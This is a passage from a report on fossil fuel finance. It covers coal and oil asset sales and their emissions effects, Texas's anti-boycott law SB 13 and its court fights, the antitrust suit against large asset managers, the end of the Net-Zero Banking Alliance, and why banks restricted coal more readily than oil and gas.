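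In 2020 BP sold its Alaskan business for $5.6 billion to Hilcorp, a privately held Texan company with no public shareholders who could file a climate resolution. Private equity funds, which pool money from pension funds and wealthy investors to buy whole companies, disclose much less than listed companies. Climate pressure is one reason companies sell assets, but they also sell to repay debt, pay dividends or concentrate on one region, as Malek, Baxter and colleagues point out in *Transferred Emissions*, a study for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group.

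A sale changes an asset's effect on the climate only if the new owner runs the asset differently. The new owner might produce more, close the site later, let more methane escape or leave the clean-up to somebody else.

### BHP's sale of two Queensland mines

In October 2023 the Australian miner Whitehaven agreed to buy the Daunia and Blackwater mines, which produce mostly metallurgical coal, from BHP and its partner Mitsubishi for US$3.2 billion. BHP had said the mines would struggle to compete for capital within the company, according to Creamer Media's *Whitehaven completes metallurgical coal buy from BHP*, so climate pressure was at most part of the reason for the sale. The lenders to the deal were less scrutinized than Whitehaven, which is publicly listed and publishes the mines' output every quarter.

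Whitehaven Coal (2023) agreed to pay the sellers $2.1 billion at the start and the other $1.1 billion within three years, so in effect the sellers lent it a third of the price. They would also receive 35% of the mines' revenue above certain coal prices for three years, up to $900 million. With taxes and fees, the initial bill was almost $2.4 billion. Whitehaven planned to pay 62% of that from its own cash and the rest with a $900 million short-term loan from Bank of America and the investment bank Jefferies.

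To replace the short-term loan, Whitehaven borrowed $1.1 billion for five years from 17 private credit providers and one bank, Bank of America, according to Mining Weekly's *Private credit dominates Whitehaven Coal's $1.1bn loan*. The largest lender was a Hong Kong hedge fund, Asia Research & Capital Management, with $185 million. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, also took part. Mining Weekly attributed the private lenders' dominance to banks' reluctance to finance polluting projects. Private lenders had ample money to take the banks' place, since private credit had grown worldwide from about $500 billion at the end of 2015 to $1.7 trillion by mid-2023.

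Private credit usually costs more than a bank loan, and Whitehaven's later refinancing gives a rough idea of how much more. In April 2026 the company repaid the $1.1 billion loan and some smaller debts with $900 million of bonds and a $600 million bank facility. Whitehaven Coal's *March 2026 (Q3 FY26) Quarterly Production Report* (2026) put its new cost of debt at about 6.3%. In its announcement of the bond sale, Whitehaven Coal (2026) expected to save A$50–55 million (roughly US$35–38 million) a year in interest. The saving equals a little over three percentage points of interest on the $1.1 billion loan, though it also reflects the smaller debts and the fact that Whitehaven had by then paid for most of its purchase. The saving is less than 2% of the $2.3 billion that the two mines earned in their second year under Whitehaven.

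The banks' reluctance raised Whitehaven's borrowing costs but didn't stop the purchase. Private lenders supplied all the money that the banks didn't (*r* = 1 in the leverage identity), at a higher price. Two years later, banks and bond investors replaced the private lenders.

The mines have produced more since the sale. In the nine months before BHP handed them over in April 2024, they produced about 10 million tonnes, according to its *Operational review for the year ended 30 June 2024* (2024). In the same nine months of 2025–26, they produced 11.5 million tonnes for Whitehaven, about 15% more. Weather can change a Queensland mine's output by that much, and the two mines are still well short of the 17.3 million tonnes a year that Whitehaven forecast when it bought them. But if BHP would have withheld investment from them, the sale has probably led to more coal being mined, and Whitehaven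 expects Blackwater to last more than 50 years.

The purchase also made Whitehaven look less like a thermal coal company. Whitehaven Coal (2023) predicted in an investor presentation that mining more metallurgical coal would improve its access to funding and insurance. Thermal coal had provided about 83% of its revenue over the previous decade, but only 43% in the year to June 2026, according to Whitehaven Coal's *June 2026 (Q4 FY26) Quarterly Production Report* (2026). Yet its New South Wales mines, which sell almost entirely thermal coal, mined 20.2 million tonnes that year, up from 18.2 million in the year before the deal. A bank that refuses miners earning more than half their revenue from thermal coal would have rejected Whitehaven before the purchase but could accept it now, even though it mines more thermal coal.

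### Anglo American and Glencore

Anglo American left thermal coal in South Africa in June 2021 by moving its coal mines there into a new listed company, Thungela, and giving the shares to its own shareholders. No buyer needed financing, so lenders could not stop the transfer by refusing to provide it. Thungela mines only coal, so it is unlikely to respond to critics by leaving the business. In 2023 it bought control of another coal mine, Ensham in Queensland.

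Glencore, by contrast, bought out BHP and Anglo American, its partners in the Cerrejón coal mine in Colombia, in 2022. It later considered splitting off its coal business but decided against it in August 2024 after consulting shareholders, most of whom preferred the cash that coal brings in. Glencore had long argued that a diversified company could wind down its mines responsibly, whereas a new owner might expand them. The argument has some merit, because shareholders of a diversified miner can press for closures without putting the whole company out of business. But keeping coal mines doesn't commit a company to winding them down, and Glencore still has a stake in some that are expanding, as in New South Wales.

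### Pollution after a sale

In *Sustainability or Greenwashing?* (2025), Duchin, Gao and Xu examined 888 sales of polluting American industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. They scored the environmental pressure on each company using measures such as pension fund ownership, coverage by ESG rating agencies and recent environmental incidents. A one-standard-deviation increase in pressure made a company 54% more likely to sell a polluting plant, but only 9–31% more likely to close plants or clean them up.

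The buyers faced less pressure than the sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately held and 4.7 points less likely to have an ESG rating. Many were the sellers' suppliers, customers or partners, so sellers could often keep using the plants they had sold.

The economists compared toxic releases, chemical by chemical, at sold plants and at plants whose owners had kept them. After the sales, releases changed by about the same amount in both groups. The economists also added up releases from all the plants of both companies, in case the seller had kept the plants it could clean up or the buyer had cut pollution elsewhere. The total did not fall. The seller's environmental rating still rose sharply, and its yearly risk of enforcement action by the Environmental Protection Agency dropped by about 5 percentage points, from an average of 7%.

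Rating agencies were therefore rewarding sellers for a change of owner. But pollution at the sold plants did not get worse either, which is evidence against the claim that sales are harmful. The data cover toxic chemicals, not greenhouse gases, from factories in general, so they are only indirect evidence about mines and oilfields.

Buyers also paid less for the dirtiest plants. If companies expect such a discount, a dirty plant becomes slightly less attractive to build, much as investors shunning a polluter's shares raises its cost of capital in the model by Heinkel and colleagues. That would be a benefit of the pressure that comparing sold and unsold plants can't detect.

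### Power plants and their closing dates

Power plants allow a more direct test because American regulators record when each one opens, what it burns and when it shuts. *The Shifting Finance of Electricity Generation* (Andonov and Rauh, 2024) tracks the ownership of more than 11,000 plants from 2005 to 2020. Listed American utilities' share of electricity generation fell from 70% to 54% over that period, while the share of private equity, institutional investors (such as pension funds) and foreign listed companies rose from 7% to 24%.

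| Type of plant | Share of 2020 generation owned by private equity, institutional investors and foreign companies |
|---|---|
| Wind | 58% |
| Solar | 47% |
| Natural gas | 34% |
| Coal | 10% |

The coal share is much lower than would be expected if utilities were dumping their dirtiest plants on these new owners. Andonov and Rauh tested this with a competing risks model, which estimates how likely a utility is to sell or close a plant, given the plant's age and fuel. Utilities sold 656 of the 2,767 larger plants they had owned, mostly fairly new gas plants. They tended to close old plants and coal plants rather than sell them.

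The study also found that private equity firms closed plants at about the same rate as utilities closed plants of similar age, size and fuel. Foreign companies closed them at about half that rate. To match the utilities' rate, foreign companies would have had to close 23 more fossil fuel plants over the 16 years, or 1.4 a year nationwide. These foreign owners are listed energy companies from Europe, Canada and Asia, so a lack of public scrutiny is unlikely to explain their slower closures.

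For coal alone, private equity owners seemed slower to close plants, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new owners had so few coal plants that the study could easily miss a moderate delay. Its data also end in 2020, before the gas crisis of 2022 made old plants more valuable.

The new owners generally ran their plants more efficiently, with their fossil fuel plants burning about 5% less fuel per unit of electricity than the utilities' did. Plants that utilities had sold became more efficient within two years. Andonov and Rauh found no sign that the new owners ran the plants more intensively.

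Campaigners tend to cite the size of private equity's holdings. Americans for Financial Reform (2022), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, counted 683 American power plants under private equity ownership in September 2021, with 14% of the country's generating capacity. But the firms built many of these plants rather than buying them from utilities. In PJM, an electricity market covering 13 eastern and midwestern states, private investors developed more than 80% of the efficient combined-cycle gas capacity added since 2011, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute. Private equity's funding of new gas plants probably affects the climate more than its purchases of old coal plants.

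### Flaring, methane and idle wells

The case that sales do harm is stronger for oil and gas, where emissions depend heavily on how carefully the operator works. Oil wells often produce gas as well. An operator that has no pipeline for the gas, or doesn't want to pay for one, may burn it off in a flare, which releases carbon dioxide and some unburned methane.

Malek and colleagues looked at 2,995 sales of oil and gas production assets between 2017 and 2021. Listed companies sold to private ones 886 times, while private companies sold to listed ones 541 times. In 155 deals, about 5% of the total, the seller had a net-zero target and the buyer had none. These deals were worth $86.4 billion and were more than twice as common as deals in which only the buyer had a target. In 298 deals, the seller had promised to limit flaring and the buyer had not. Deals that weakened at least one climate commitment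 rose from 10% of the total in 2018 to 15% in 2021.

These figures measure owners' promises, not emissions. Malek and colleagues also applied the promises that companies had made by early 2022 to every earlier deal, so a company that sold a field in 2017 and adopted a net-zero target in 2021 counts as a committed seller. This is reasonable for judging who runs the field now, but it can't show that the target caused the sale. In most of the deals, neither the buyer nor the seller had made a commitment, so none was lost in the sale.

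EDF's three case studies come closer to measuring what changed after a sale. The clearest is Umuechem, an oilfield in the Niger Delta that Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold to Trans-Niger Oil & Gas in January 2021. Satellites had detected almost no routine flaring there since 2013. After the sale, flaring rose to around 4.1 million cubic feet a week. The buyer's owner wanted to triple oil production, so the sale changed the plans for output as well as the care taken with gas.

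A sale in Texas is less convincing evidence. EDF's heading for it is "Asset transfer results in significantly higher flaring", but flaring was already high before the sale. Oasis Petroleum, the listed seller, was burning off 11.7% of its gas there, compared with 1.5% across the surrounding Delaware Basin. The rate hardly changed under the private equity-backed buyer, Percussion, while the basin's average fell by 38%.

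Idle wells can leak methane for decades unless they are plugged with cement. In July 2021 Apache sold about 2,100 wells in West Texas, 859 of them idle, to Slant, a small private equity-backed company. Apache had been plugging 169 wells a year in the region, a rate at which it would finish its remaining idle wells in about nine years. At Slant's past rate, plugging the wells it bought would take more than 120 years. Slant may speed up now that it owns so many, but by the time of the study it had plugged two.

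Selling old wells to a small company also risks leaving taxpayers with the cleanup bill if the buyer goes bankrupt. For polluting plants, Duchin and colleagues estimated in a draft of their study that buyers were on average less likely to default than sellers. Wells near the end of their lives could be different, because they bring in little money and the main cost is still to come.

EDF chose its cases from deals that it already considered risky and had good data on, and it says they are not representative. The cases show that a sale can raise emissions or delay a clean-up, but how often this happens is still unknown. None of the cases includes direct measurements of methane leaks.

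### Conditions of sale and early closure

Sale contracts could preserve obligations that might otherwise disappear when an asset changes hands. *Tackling Transferred Emissions*, published in January 2023 by the Environmental Defense Fund and the investor group Ceres, sets out principles and sample clauses for doing this. The seller would examine the buyer's record before the deal, and the contract would cover emissions reporting, reduction targets and the eventual decommissioning of the site. S&P Global reported that sellers would require buyers to continue their emissions reduction plans.

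The principles are voluntary, and a seller that insists on them can expect a lower price. They are also hard to enforce, because normally only the seller could sue over a broken clause, and a company that has left a field has little reason to pay for a lawsuit. Deferred payments could help by keeping the seller involved for several years. BHP's deal with Whitehaven used them to give the sellers a share of high coal prices, but a contract could instead reduce the final price if the buyer plugged its wells on time. Most sale contracts are confidential, so it is hard to find out whether any include such terms.

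A more ambitious remedy is a managed phase-out fund, which buys a coal plant to close it early. The fund borrows cheaply, often with help from a development bank, so it can pay the old owner and recover its money in fewer years of operation. In 2022 the Philippine energy company ACEN sold a coal plant in South Luzon to investors on terms that require it to close by 2040. Most coal companies refuse to give a binding closure date, but nobody will know for years whether the owners keep to this one. The old owner could also spend the proceeds on another fossil fuel plant unless the contract forbids it.

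A bank that refuses all services to companies with coal plants would have to make an exception for a fund that buys the plants to phase them out. The exception needs to require a firm date for closing the plants, or any private equity buyer could claim to be managing a phase-out.

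## The American political backlash against banks that restrict fossil fuel lending

In 2017 Seattle's council voted not to renew the city's contract with Wells Fargo after the bank had lent to the Dakota Access Pipeline. Texas used the same tactic to support fossil fuels in 2021, when it began withholding public business from financial firms it accused of boycotting the industry. Other Republican-led states passed similar laws, and some states sued large investors over coal. In 2025 the federal government began pressuring banks too.

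### Texas Senate Bill 13

Senate Bill 13 (SB 13) penalises financial firms that "boycott energy companies". As Duckworth, Huber and Pierce explain in *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law*, this means refusing to deal with fossil fuel companies, ending business with them, or taking any other action "intended to penalize, inflict economic harm on, or limit commercial relations with" them. The law exempts actions with an "ordinary business purpose". A bank that turns away a coal miner because it doubts the miner can repay should therefore be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a bank that turns the miner away under a public climate policy it adopted partly because it expected coal to lose money.

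The state comptroller, Texas's chief financial officer, decides which firms are boycotting and keeps a list of them. Glenn Hegar, then the comptroller, published the first list in August 2022. It named ten firms, including BlackRock, according to Texas Public Radio (2022).

Five state retirement funds and the fund that supports Texas's public schools may not invest in a listed firm. They must also sell any publicly traded securities of the firm that they own, unless they can show that selling would probably lose them money or move their returns away from their benchmark, according to IEEFA's *Anti-ESG Legislation* (2026). The law also requires companies seeking government contracts to confirm in writing that they do not and will not boycott energy companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Fossil Fuels Ruling May Be a Step Back for ‘Anti-ESG’ Laws* (2026). Banks need such contracts to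 underwrite bonds for the state's cities and school districts.

BlackRock lost the management of billions of dollars of Texas public money, and the state let the company return only after it had left two climate groups, according to *From Boardrooms to Courtrooms*. The money was a tiny part of the more than $10 trillion that BlackRock manages, so the company was probably more worried that other states would do the same.

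Texas had already used this kind of law against companies that boycott Israel, and SB 13 became a model for other states. In *Gas, Guns, and Governments*, Garrett and Ivanov (2023) counted 16 other states that had passed or were considering similar measures, including Arizona, Indiana, Kentucky, Missouri, Ohio, Oklahoma, South Dakota, West Virginia and Wyoming. Louisiana's governor vetoed a similar bill, but the state's attorney general still rejected some bond underwriters on anti-ESG grounds.

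### What Texas borrowers paid

Citigroup, JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America and Fidelity, five of the largest underwriters of Texas municipal bonds, left the state's market when SB 13 took effect in September 2021. Garrett, an economist at the Wharton School, and Ivanov, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, estimated how much more the state's cities, school districts and other public borrowers paid without them.

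They worked out what share of each borrower's bonds the five banks had underwritten between 2007 and 2016. They then tested whether borrowing costs rose most for those that had relied on the five banks most:

**bond yield = λ × (past reliance on the five banks × after September 2021) + borrower effect + date effect + maturity effect + error**

The yield is the annual return investors receive, and therefore what the borrower pays. The borrower effect controls for lasting differences between borrowers, and the date effect controls for general changes in interest rates.

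The table shows the change for each additional standard deviation (24 percentage points) of reliance. The figures come from Garrett and Ivanov's (2022) slides on an earlier version of *Gas, Guns, and Governments*.

| Outcome | Change after September 2021 |
|---|---|
| Yield on new bonds | +0.097 percentage points |
| Chance of negotiating a price with one underwriter instead of holding an auction | +8 percentage points |
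| Number of bidders at an auction | −0.77 |
| Winning yield at an auction | +0.036 percentage points |

Borrowers that had sold most of their bonds through the five banks paid up to 0.41 percentage points more.

To calculate the total cost for Texas, Garrett and Ivanov started from the five banks' past share of the market, about 38% when weighted by the amount borrowed. That is 1.59 standard deviations, so yields were about 0.15 percentage points higher on average. On the $31.7 billion that Texas borrowers raised in the first eight months, the extra interest comes to about $49 million a year. They then multiplied this by the bonds' duration, roughly the average number of years that investors wait for their money, which gives $303 million for a duration of 6.2 years and $532 million for 10.9 years. They rounded this to $300–500 million in the 2023 paper. The figure covers the whole life of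 the bonds issued in those eight months.

The estimate would be wrong if the borrowers that relied on the five banks had faced other problems at the same time. The two economists acknowledge in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Texas Tax* that these were typically the largest borrowers in the state. When the economists compared them with similar borrowers outside Texas, the increase for each standard deviation was still between 0.08 and 0.12 percentage points.

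A bigger problem is that the study can't separate the effects of SB 13 from those of Senate Bill 19, which took effect the same day and bars government contracts with companies that discriminate against the firearms industry. Citigroup, JPMorgan, Goldman and Bank of America all restricted their business with gun companies in 2018, and Garrett and Ivanov think the firearms law was aimed particularly at them. Financial Advisor's *Texas's Wall Street Showdown Over Gun Laws Costs Taxpayers Hundreds of Millions* attributes the banks' exit to the firearms law alone. The comptroller didn't publish his list of energy boycotters until four months after the study period ended. The written confirmations SB 13 requires may have kept some banks away before then, but much of the $300–500 million is probably the cost of the firearms law.

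The cost may also have been temporary. Citigroup stayed away for only a few months, and JPMorgan was already moving to return in 2022.

Despite these problems, the study is useful evidence on substitution. Texas had 62 regularly active underwriters, and those that remained could easily sell the bonds the five banks would have sold. Public borrowers still got their money (*r* was close to 1 in the leverage identity), but they paid more for it.

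Garrett and Ivanov estimate in an article for PRI that the five banks also lost between $54 million and $95 million in underwriting profits over the eight months.

### The state's reply

Two Democratic members of Congress wrote to Texas in May 2024 about this study and another by the Texas Association of Business Chambers of Commerce Foundation. Hegar answered that the studies were "erroneous and fundamentally flawed", according to The Bond Buyer's *Texas, Oklahoma clap back at attacks on anti-ESG laws*.

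Isaac and Ginn (2024) made a more detailed case for the laws in *Texas Anti-ESG Laws Are Working as Intended*, written for the American Energy Institute, a group that supports them. The business foundation had claimed that underwriting fees more than doubled after the laws took effect, to $12.03 for every $1,000 of bonds. But the state's Bond Review Board had calculated its averages for 2022 and 2023 differently from earlier years. The board's corrected figure was $6.38, barely above the 2015–2021 average of $6.03. This convincingly rebuts the foundation's cost estimate, which depended on the faulty data.

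Isaac and Ginn argue that weaker competition would show up first in fees, and that fees have not risen. This does not answer Garrett and Ivanov, who measured interest. At an auction, the underwriter that offers the lowest yield wins, so a borrower with fewer bidders can pay more interest while fees stay the same. Garrett and Ivanov's lower estimate of the extra interest is about $9.60 for every $1,000 borrowed, far more than the 35-cent rise in fees.

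### American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar

The American Sustainable Business Council sued Texas over SB 13 in 2024. The comptroller had put investment funds run by two of the council's members on his list. On 3 February 2026, federal district judge Alan Albright ruled the law unconstitutional and barred the state from enforcing it.

Albright held that SB 13 violates the First Amendment because "any action" intended to penalise energy companies could include speaking about the risks of fossil fuels or joining a group that opposes them. He also held that the law is too vague to satisfy the Fourteenth Amendment, because a firm can't tell what would count as limiting commercial relations. The comptroller had listed firms that said they were acting for ordinary business purposes, without explaining why he didn't believe them. According to Jones Day's *Federal Court Finds Texas Energy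 Antiboycott Statute Unconstitutional* (2026), the court found it "difficult to imagine" any conduct that had no ordinary business purpose and was not protected expression.

An Oklahoma court had already blocked that state's version of the law in *Keenan v. Russ*, a decision Duckworth and her colleagues date to October 2024. They report that Oklahoma's wording was nearly identical and that the court also relied on free speech. But the court applied Oklahoma's constitution, so its decision carries little weight in other states.

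Texas appealed within days. Albright refused in April to suspend his order, but the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended it in a single sentence on 29 May, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hancock*. Texas then resumed enforcing the law while the appeal continued, Pierog (2026) reported in *Texas resumes enforcing fossil fuel 'boycotter' law after appeals court action*.

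Only one of the three appeal judges, James Ho, explained his vote. "S.B. 13 is about spending, not speech," he wrote in the Fifth Circuit's *American Sustainable Business Council v. Hegar* (2026). He argued that an investment decision expresses nothing by itself, and that a state may refuse to deal with firms that discriminate, just as Congress can attach conditions to federal money. He relied on an appeals court decision that upheld Arkansas's law against boycotting Israel, whereas Albright had relied on cases that ruled against Texas's own law on Israel boycotts.

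The appeal therefore depends largely on how broadly the judges read "any action". The state has a good case if the phrase covers only business decisions, but the law punishes speech if it also covers public statements and membership of climate groups.

### The antitrust case over coal

Opponents of climate alliances also use antitrust law. Critics of the insurers' alliance argued that competitors may not agree to refuse the same customers. Texas and ten other states made a different argument in November 2024, when they sued the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street over their shares in competing coal companies.

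Suppose two miners each produce 100 million tonnes of coal a year at a cost of $30 a tonne and sell it for $40 a tonne. Their combined profit is $2 billion. If one miner cuts production alone, its rival can take its customers. But if both cut production by 10% and the price rises to $46, their combined profit rises to almost $2.9 billion. An investor with large stakes in both companies gains from the cut, while power companies pay more for their coal.

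The states allege that the three managers used their votes and influence in this way, reducing coal production and raising prices between 2019 and 2022. They say the managers' membership of Climate Action 100+ and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, two investor groups with climate goals, is evidence of an agreement. They accuse the managers of breaking the Sherman Act, which bans agreements in restraint of trade, and the Clayton Act, which bans buying or using shares to reduce competition but exempts purely passive investors. The federal government filed a statement supporting the states in May 2025.

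On 1 August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. He ruled that the alleged conduct would break the law if it had happened, without deciding whether it had. That conduct included voting against coal company directors who had disclosed too little about climate risk. At a hearing two months earlier, the judge had wondered whether asking companies for more disclosure was enough to support the lawsuit, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

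BlackRock called the states' theory "absurd" in a statement to ESG Today (*Texas Judge Greenlights Multi-State Lawsuit Accusing BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street*). It argues that coal production fell because demand from power stations fell. The long decline of American coal supports this, since it began years before the asset managers joined any climate group. But falling demand normally lowers prices, so the states will point out that coal prices rose. BlackRock can answer that energy prices in general soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. The case is hard to reconcile with campaigners' complaint that the same managers do too little. If the states are right, investors who kept their shares and voted them did more to reduce coal production than any study of shareholder resolutions has shown.

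Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to withdraw from the Principles for Responsible Investment, and for five years it may not urge companies to cut their emissions, belong to groups that require climate commitments, or threaten to sell its shares to influence a company. Campaigners therefore can't expect one of the world's largest shareholders to vote for climate goals.

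BlackRock and State Street were still fighting the case in May 2026. They had asked the judge to dismiss the claims about electricity buyers, arguing that too many other companies stand between a coal shareholder and an electricity bill.

The states also want the court to be able to make the managers sell shares. S&P Global reported that the case could drive a large amount of investment out of listed American coal companies, an outcome divestment campaigners have long wanted.

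The Texas attorney general leads this case and also defends SB 13. In November 2026 Texans elected a new attorney general and a new governor, and Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* calls the result a "historic blue shift". The new attorney general could take a different view of the case and the law, though the other states could continue the coal case without Texas.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

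The banks' own alliance began in 2021 and had 144 members by October 2024. Members promised to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050 or sooner. Critics said the alliance was in effect organising a boycott of oil and gas. In 2023 Ken Paxton, then the Texas attorney general, began reviewing whether JPMorgan and other members had broken SB 13 by joining, according to *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (Knight, 2025).

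The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between the November 2024 presidential election and Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton called the departures "a major step in the right direction", and his office closed its reviews of four of the banks. Canada's six largest banks left before the end of January.

In April 2025 the alliance tried to keep its other members by dropping the requirement that banks set targets consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer (ESG Dive, 2025). On 3 October the remaining members voted to close the alliance immediately. Jessop (2025), in *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, linked the departures to American lawmakers' allegations that membership breached antitrust rules. The alliance's guidance on setting targets is still available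 to any bank.

The closure may have had little direct effect on lending, since Sastry and her colleagues found that banks with broad climate pledges had not divested more than others. But alliance members had to report against common rules, which made it easier for campaigners to accuse a bank of breaking a promise.

### Debanking and reputation risk

In August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. The order targets debanking, the refusal of services to lawful customers because of their politics, religion or line of business. It requires regulators to refer unlawful cases to the US attorney general.

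Two of the regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), followed it in April 2026 with a rule on reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity will harm a bank. Examiners may no longer criticise or penalise a bank over reputation risk, or encourage it to drop a customer because of the customer's views or lawful but unpopular business, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). The rule took effect on 9 June, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize rules eliminating reputation risk from supervision* (2026).

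The rule restrains regulators but does not require banks to lend, so a bank can still refuse a coal company. However, the OCC can influence that decision in other ways. It now considers whether a bank has engaged in debanking when it reviews the bank's licence applications and rates its service to local communities. Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, said in a statement (OCC, 2026) that neither banks nor regulators should restrict services because of a customer's "lawful business activities".

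In December, the OCC (2025) reported on its review of policies at nine large banks, including JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo. It found that between 2020 and 2023 most of them had restricted financing for Arctic oil and gas and for new or expanded coal mines and power plants. Some had also refused companies that earned more than a certain share of their revenue from coal. A unit of one bank explained its coal restrictions by citing "a high level of protest, headline and mission-related reputation risk".

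The OCC's findings are very strong evidence that protest influenced a bank's rules. They are much weaker evidence of debanking, because the OCC describes written policies and names no coal or oil company that lost a loan. It also counts a policy as a restriction even if it only requires senior staff to approve a deal. By that definition, the case-by-case reviews that replaced the bans at JPMorgan and Bank of America are restrictions too. The OCC says its findings are preliminary and that it is still studying how banks applied their policies.

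### Politics, profit and energy security

Politics best explains why the American banks left the alliance. Six competing banks left within a few weeks of one another, just after a presidential election and before the new president took office. Nothing in the energy market changed that quickly. JPMorgan gave no reason for leaving, but said it would support low-carbon technology "while advancing energy security".

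Politics probably also explains much of why banks withdrew their coal policies. Goldman had almost halved its thermal coal financing before it dropped its exclusions in December 2025, so keeping them does not seem to have been losing it much business. JPMorgan dropped its exclusions two months after the executive order. Bank of America acted in 2023, when several Republican-led states were pressing banks on the subject but the federal government was not yet doing so.

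The rise in lending has more to do with profit. Most of the 2024 rebound came before the election, and cheaper borrowing and growing American gas exports can explain much of it even if the banks' principles did not change. Energy security may also have mattered, since shareholder support for climate resolutions began to fall in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine made governments worry more about energy supplies.

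The causes are hard to separate completely, because political threats work partly by making a policy unprofitable. A bank that earns little from coal loses little whether it refuses to finance coal or drops that refusal. Once Texas had made climate policies even slightly costly, a bank needed a stronger reason to keep them. HSBC and Barclays, as British banks, had less to fear from Texas than American banks did, but they also left the alliance. Both do business in the United States, and by then most of the large competitors they had joined with had left, so staying would have brought them legal risk for little benefit.

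### Campaigners after the Citigroup protests

In the summer of 2024 climate activists protested for months outside Citigroup's headquarters in Manhattan, sometimes forming a human chain to block the front door. Alec Connon, one of the main organisers, regularly took part. Citigroup's fossil fuel financing has since increased, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Deals Have Net-Zero Activists Axing Playbook* (2026). Banking on Climate Chaos puts the increase in 2025 at under 3%, less than half the average for the 65 banks it covers. The protests may have restrained the bank slightly, but they did not produce the cut the activists wanted or a new policy like the one Rainforest Action Network won from Citigroup in 2004.

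Bloomberg Law reported that activists were abandoning their old methods by February 2026. One alternative was to campaign against bank directors, as ShareAction and Market Forces did that year, presenting climate policy as a question of how well boards manage risk. That argument suits the new rules better than a street protest does, because the OCC accepts that a bank may refuse a customer after objectively assessing the risk, but not because the customer is unpopular.

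Campaigners can also seek legislation, as the coalition behind Banking on Climate Chaos now does. In the United States, a law against fossil fuel financing would have to start in the states, because federal policy is moving the other way. California, Vermont and Connecticut already promote divestment from fossil fuels, as Isaac and Ginn complain. A state that went further and denied contracts to banks that finance coal would be copying SB 13's method, and could use Judge Ho's argument to defend itself in court.

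## Why coal was easier to cut off than oil and gas

The American banks that dropped their coal exclusions in 2023 and 2025 had far fewer restrictions on oil and gas. Campaigners had pressed these banks over both industries, but coal companies were in a weaker position in almost every way that matters to a campaign.

### How the two industries differ

The table gives one figure for each difference. Most of the oil and gas financing figures come from Banking on Climate Chaos, and those for coal come from Urgewald, which draws on the same data.

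| | Coal | Oil and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on outside capital | Whitehaven borrowed 38% of the initial cost of two mines | ExxonMobil could pay for all its investment in 2024 |
| Profits and cash flow | An index of American coal companies lost over 90% of its value from 2011 to 2017 | ExxonMobil's operations brought in $55 billion of cash in 2024 |
| Size of borrowers | The whole industry raised about $45 billion a year from banks outside China | One Canadian pipeline company, Enbridge, raised $24 billion in 2025 |
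| Value to banks | About 4% of JPMorgan's fossil fuel financing in 2025 | Most of the other 96% |
| Cheaper substitutes | Coal's share of American electricity fell from 50% to 30% between 2005 and 2017 | A $10 rise in the oil price costs importing countries about $160 billion a year |
| Political support | Outside China and India, the number of countries with coal plants planned or under construction fell from 38 to 32 in a year | Two state oil companies, ADNOC and Saudi Aramco, raised $29 billion in 2025 |

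The coal industry and the oil and gas industry both need a lot of capital. Green and Vallee note that capital accounted for 81% of the value added in "petroleum and coal products" in 2021, but that category is mostly oil refining. Large oil companies can use their profits or sell bonds, while many coal companies depend on their banks.

Coal may have been easier to cut off mainly because it is easier to replace. A power company can switch from coal to gas, wind or solar without its customers noticing. Drivers with petrol cars can't switch fuel when oil becomes expensive, so importing countries mostly pay the higher price. Gas was also one of the fuels that replaced coal, so a bank could stop financing coal and earn fees from financing gas.

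Lenders seem confident that oil and gas will last. Banking on Climate Chaos found that almost $8 billion of corporate loans to fossil fuel companies, including a $1.7 billion loan to the oil and gas company Remal Energy, fall due after 2050.

Chinese banks finance coal freely because the government backs it. Coal was easier to cut off than oil and gas mainly in countries where it had lost both its price advantage and its political protection.

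### The leverage identity for Whitehaven and ExxonMobil

Whitehaven borrowed 38% of the initial payment for its two Queensland mines, so *d*, the share that depended on outside capital, was 0.38. If every lender had refused and nobody had replaced them, the purchase would probably have failed.

A less extreme case is based on CONSOL Energy. The banks that left had supplied 70% of its credit line (*s* = 0.7), and it replaced about half of that (*r* = 0.5). At the same rates, Whitehaven would have been short by 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.38, or 13% of the bill, about $320 million. In fact, private lenders filled the whole gap.

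ExxonMobil generated $55.0 billion of cash from operations in 2024 and had $25.6 billion of capital spending, according to its accounts. It did not need outside money for that spending, so *d* was zero, and so was the share of investment it stood to lose, whatever its lenders did. It also paid shareholders $36 billion that year. If it had paid them less, it could have covered its investment with half the cash flow.

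These values of *d* change with prices. Whitehaven had so much cash in 2023 because coal prices had soared the year before. A coal company is most vulnerable to losing its lenders during a slump, when it has little cash and banks also have commercial reasons to stop lending.

### What the banks' policies leave out

Far fewer banks restrict oil and gas than coal, and very few restrict LNG export terminals.

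| Policy in May 2026 | Number of the 65 largest banks |
|---|---|
| Any coal policy | 44 |
| Any oil and gas policy | 34 |
| No project finance for any new LNG export terminal | 5 |
| No project finance for some new LNG export terminals | 8 |
| Full or partial limits on corporate finance for companies developing LNG terminals | 2 |

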